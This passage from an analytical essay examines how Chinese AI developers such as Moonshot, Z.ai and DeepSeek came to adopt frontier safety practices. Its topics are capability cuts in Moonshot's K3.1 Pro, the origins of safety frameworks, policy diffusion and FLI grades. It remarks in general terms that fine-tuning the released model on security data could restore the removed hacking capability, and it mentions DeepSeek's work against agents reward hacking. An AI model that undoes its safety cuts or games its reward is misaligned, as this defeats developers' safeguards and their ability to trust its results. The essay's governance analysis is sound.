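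The cuts had a modest effect. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by about 57 percentage points. They reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth. The released model would still be very useful to an attacker.

Only Moonshot can run the full comparison, because it has not released the more dangerous version. The 81% is also hard to interpret. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 flaws in the governments' test, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, perhaps because of the hints. Outsiders have been able to run the same test on K3.1 Pro as on K3 since the weights came out in early November.

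The cuts may not last, either. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of a model's initial training data is one of the most durable defences for an open model, because nobody can recover knowledge the model never had. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and made its cuts later in training, so someone who trains the released model on security data might recover much of what the company removed.

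Moonshot said it stopped where it did because it doesn't want open models to push the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a kind of risk threshold, but it rises each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, because Moonshot can then release a better one too. A fixed threshold would depend on the damage a model could do, regardless of what competitors had released.

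### Where one framework came from

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia wrote draws on several sources, and its bibliography and acknowledgements make it possible to trace many of them.

The tests come mostly from Western papers. Tse and colleagues recommend that, before release, a developer train its own model on harmful material and measure how dangerous it becomes. They cite a study in which OpenAI did this in August 2025, along with other research on tampering. Their advice on filtering training data relies on three Western papers from 2025, one from Anthropic. The Shanghai framework had already borrowed Western tests. Its biological red line is Chinese, but to check whether a model is near that line, the framework prescribes WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks that American groups led in developing.

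Of the first 60 works in Tse and colleagues' bibliography, eight come from Chinese companies, laboratories or government bodies. Most of the rest are Western, and some are international reports. One of the eight is DeepSeek's R1 paper, which Tse and colleagues cite as a warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical. They also praise the paper's peer review as good practice.

The idea of thresholds is harder to trace. American companies were publishing them by 2023, and the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines in March 2024. The overall structure also resembles that of Western policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, lists testing before and after release, internal and external oversight, and regular updates, all of which Tse and colleagues recommend. But they also cite an international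 standard on risk assessment, so some of the similarity may come from ordinary risk management, which engineers in both countries know.

Other parts come from Chinese rules. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, wants model developers and open-source communities to tell users about risks, list prohibited uses and spell out users' security duties. Tse and colleagues adopt these points. The third edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2026. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the framework sorts risks into those that arise within the technology, those that arise from its use and those that follow indirectly. The European Union instead sorts AI applications by level of risk.

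The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful AI regulator, backs TC260's work and guided the second edition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Some of the same people write both frameworks and standards. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a Chinese working group on AI safety standards, with vice-chairs from state cybersecurity bodies and a police research institute, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. An American test could therefore pass from a paper into the Shanghai framework and then into a national standard, and company engineers would have to run it even if they had never read the paper.

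Joint work is the least visible source. The framework lists no American institution among its contributors, so a count of US–China papers would miss it. But Stephen Casper of Harvard commented on the draft and is an author of six of the first 60 works in the bibliography. Concordia also discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai, and hosted the Shanghai one with FAR.AI, an American safety organisation.

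These people already knew each other. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Brian Tse of Concordia, Zhou Bowen and two Berkeley professors on the Singapore meeting's steering committee, and Casper was one of the meeting's two lead writers. Advocates of research ties value this kind of contact, but it took place through meetings and comments on a draft, without a shared grant or laboratory. The finished text does not show how much Casper's comments changed. He may have corrected a few references or explained which defences fail in practice.

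### Practice after the restrictions

Almost all of this happened after ties had weakened. The rapid growth in joint AI papers ended around 2021, and the first broad chip controls came in October 2022.

That order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because the practices themselves are new. Chinese developers could hardly have copied a safety framework in 2019, when no American company had one. The time that a practice took to cross is more informative:

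| Practice | Western example | Chinese example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework with thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, July 2025 | 22 months |
| Filtering dangerous training data | Three papers, April–August 2025 | Moonshot, October 2026 | 14–18 months |
| Letting security partners use a model first | Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months |
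| Framework for a company's own releases | Anthropic, September 2023 | None at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek by June 2026 | At least 33 months |

The delays before new practices reach China do not appear to have grown as ties have weakened. But there are only a few cases, and some practices are harder to adopt than others. Releasing a model in stages, for example, takes little skill, and OpenAI had already done it with GPT-2 in 2019. The delays might also have been shorter if ties had been closer.

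The dates don't prove that Chinese developers copied the earlier examples. Moonshot may have learned about filtering from the papers, or its engineers may have seen the effects of the security data and worked out the obvious remedy themselves. Beijing published its draft controls on technology for generating malicious code only a week before K3.1 Pro came out, too late to have shaped the model's training, although the company may have known what officials were thinking.

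Earlier contact is another possible explanation. Zhou Bowen worked for IBM in the United States for many years before he returned to China. Tse spent time in Oxford, and Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. If experience like theirs makes a Chinese organisation receptive to safety research, the practices of 2025 and 2026 still depend on the openness of earlier decades. A better test would be a Chinese developer whose leaders had neither studied nor worked abroad.

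DeepSeek comes fairly close, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in China. Of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, only Alibaba had people among the Singapore contributors, and comparing it with the other two gives mixed results. Moonshot published an unusually open account of a safety measure, while FLI gave DeepSeek an F and Alibaba a D-. DeepSeek still publishes some safety work, including the R1 results. Concordia's newsletter also covered its efforts to stop agents from reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly.

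### What is still missing

The Future of Life Institute wants Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, describe their governance and adopt a public whistleblowing policy. American companies' policies on these subjects are online. A Chinese company could write its own without restricted chips, foreign travel or an American co-author, so lack of access can't be what is stopping the three companies.

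The grades of two Western companies, xAI in California and Mistral in Paris, support that conclusion. Both can hire from the leading American laboratories and send staff to any conference, but FLI gave both an F overall, and Mistral came last. Contact with people who know how to do safety work evidently isn't enough if a company's leaders don't make safety a priority.

FLI's reviewers think the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They describe leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. A Chinese executive might answer that companies are supposed to follow the law, and that voluntary American pledges have proved easy to withdraw. If the reviewers are right about the role of regulation, the quickest way to change practice at these companies would be through the standards committee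 TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration. American researchers would then have more influence by talking to the people who draft Chinese standards than by writing papers with company engineers.

The failing grades for risk assessment are harder to explain. Some of the indicators are practices a company could copy from a paper, such as a benchmark for dangerous knowledge, but others take experience and money. In a human uplift trial, for instance, a company gives some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then compares how far each group gets with a task related to weapons. The designers have to choose a task that is realistic but safe, and judge whether the volunteers tried hard enough. A Chinese company that had never run such a trial would gain a lot from working with people who had, but American companies might be unwilling or legally unable to help. Chinese companies may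 also run more of these tests than they publish.
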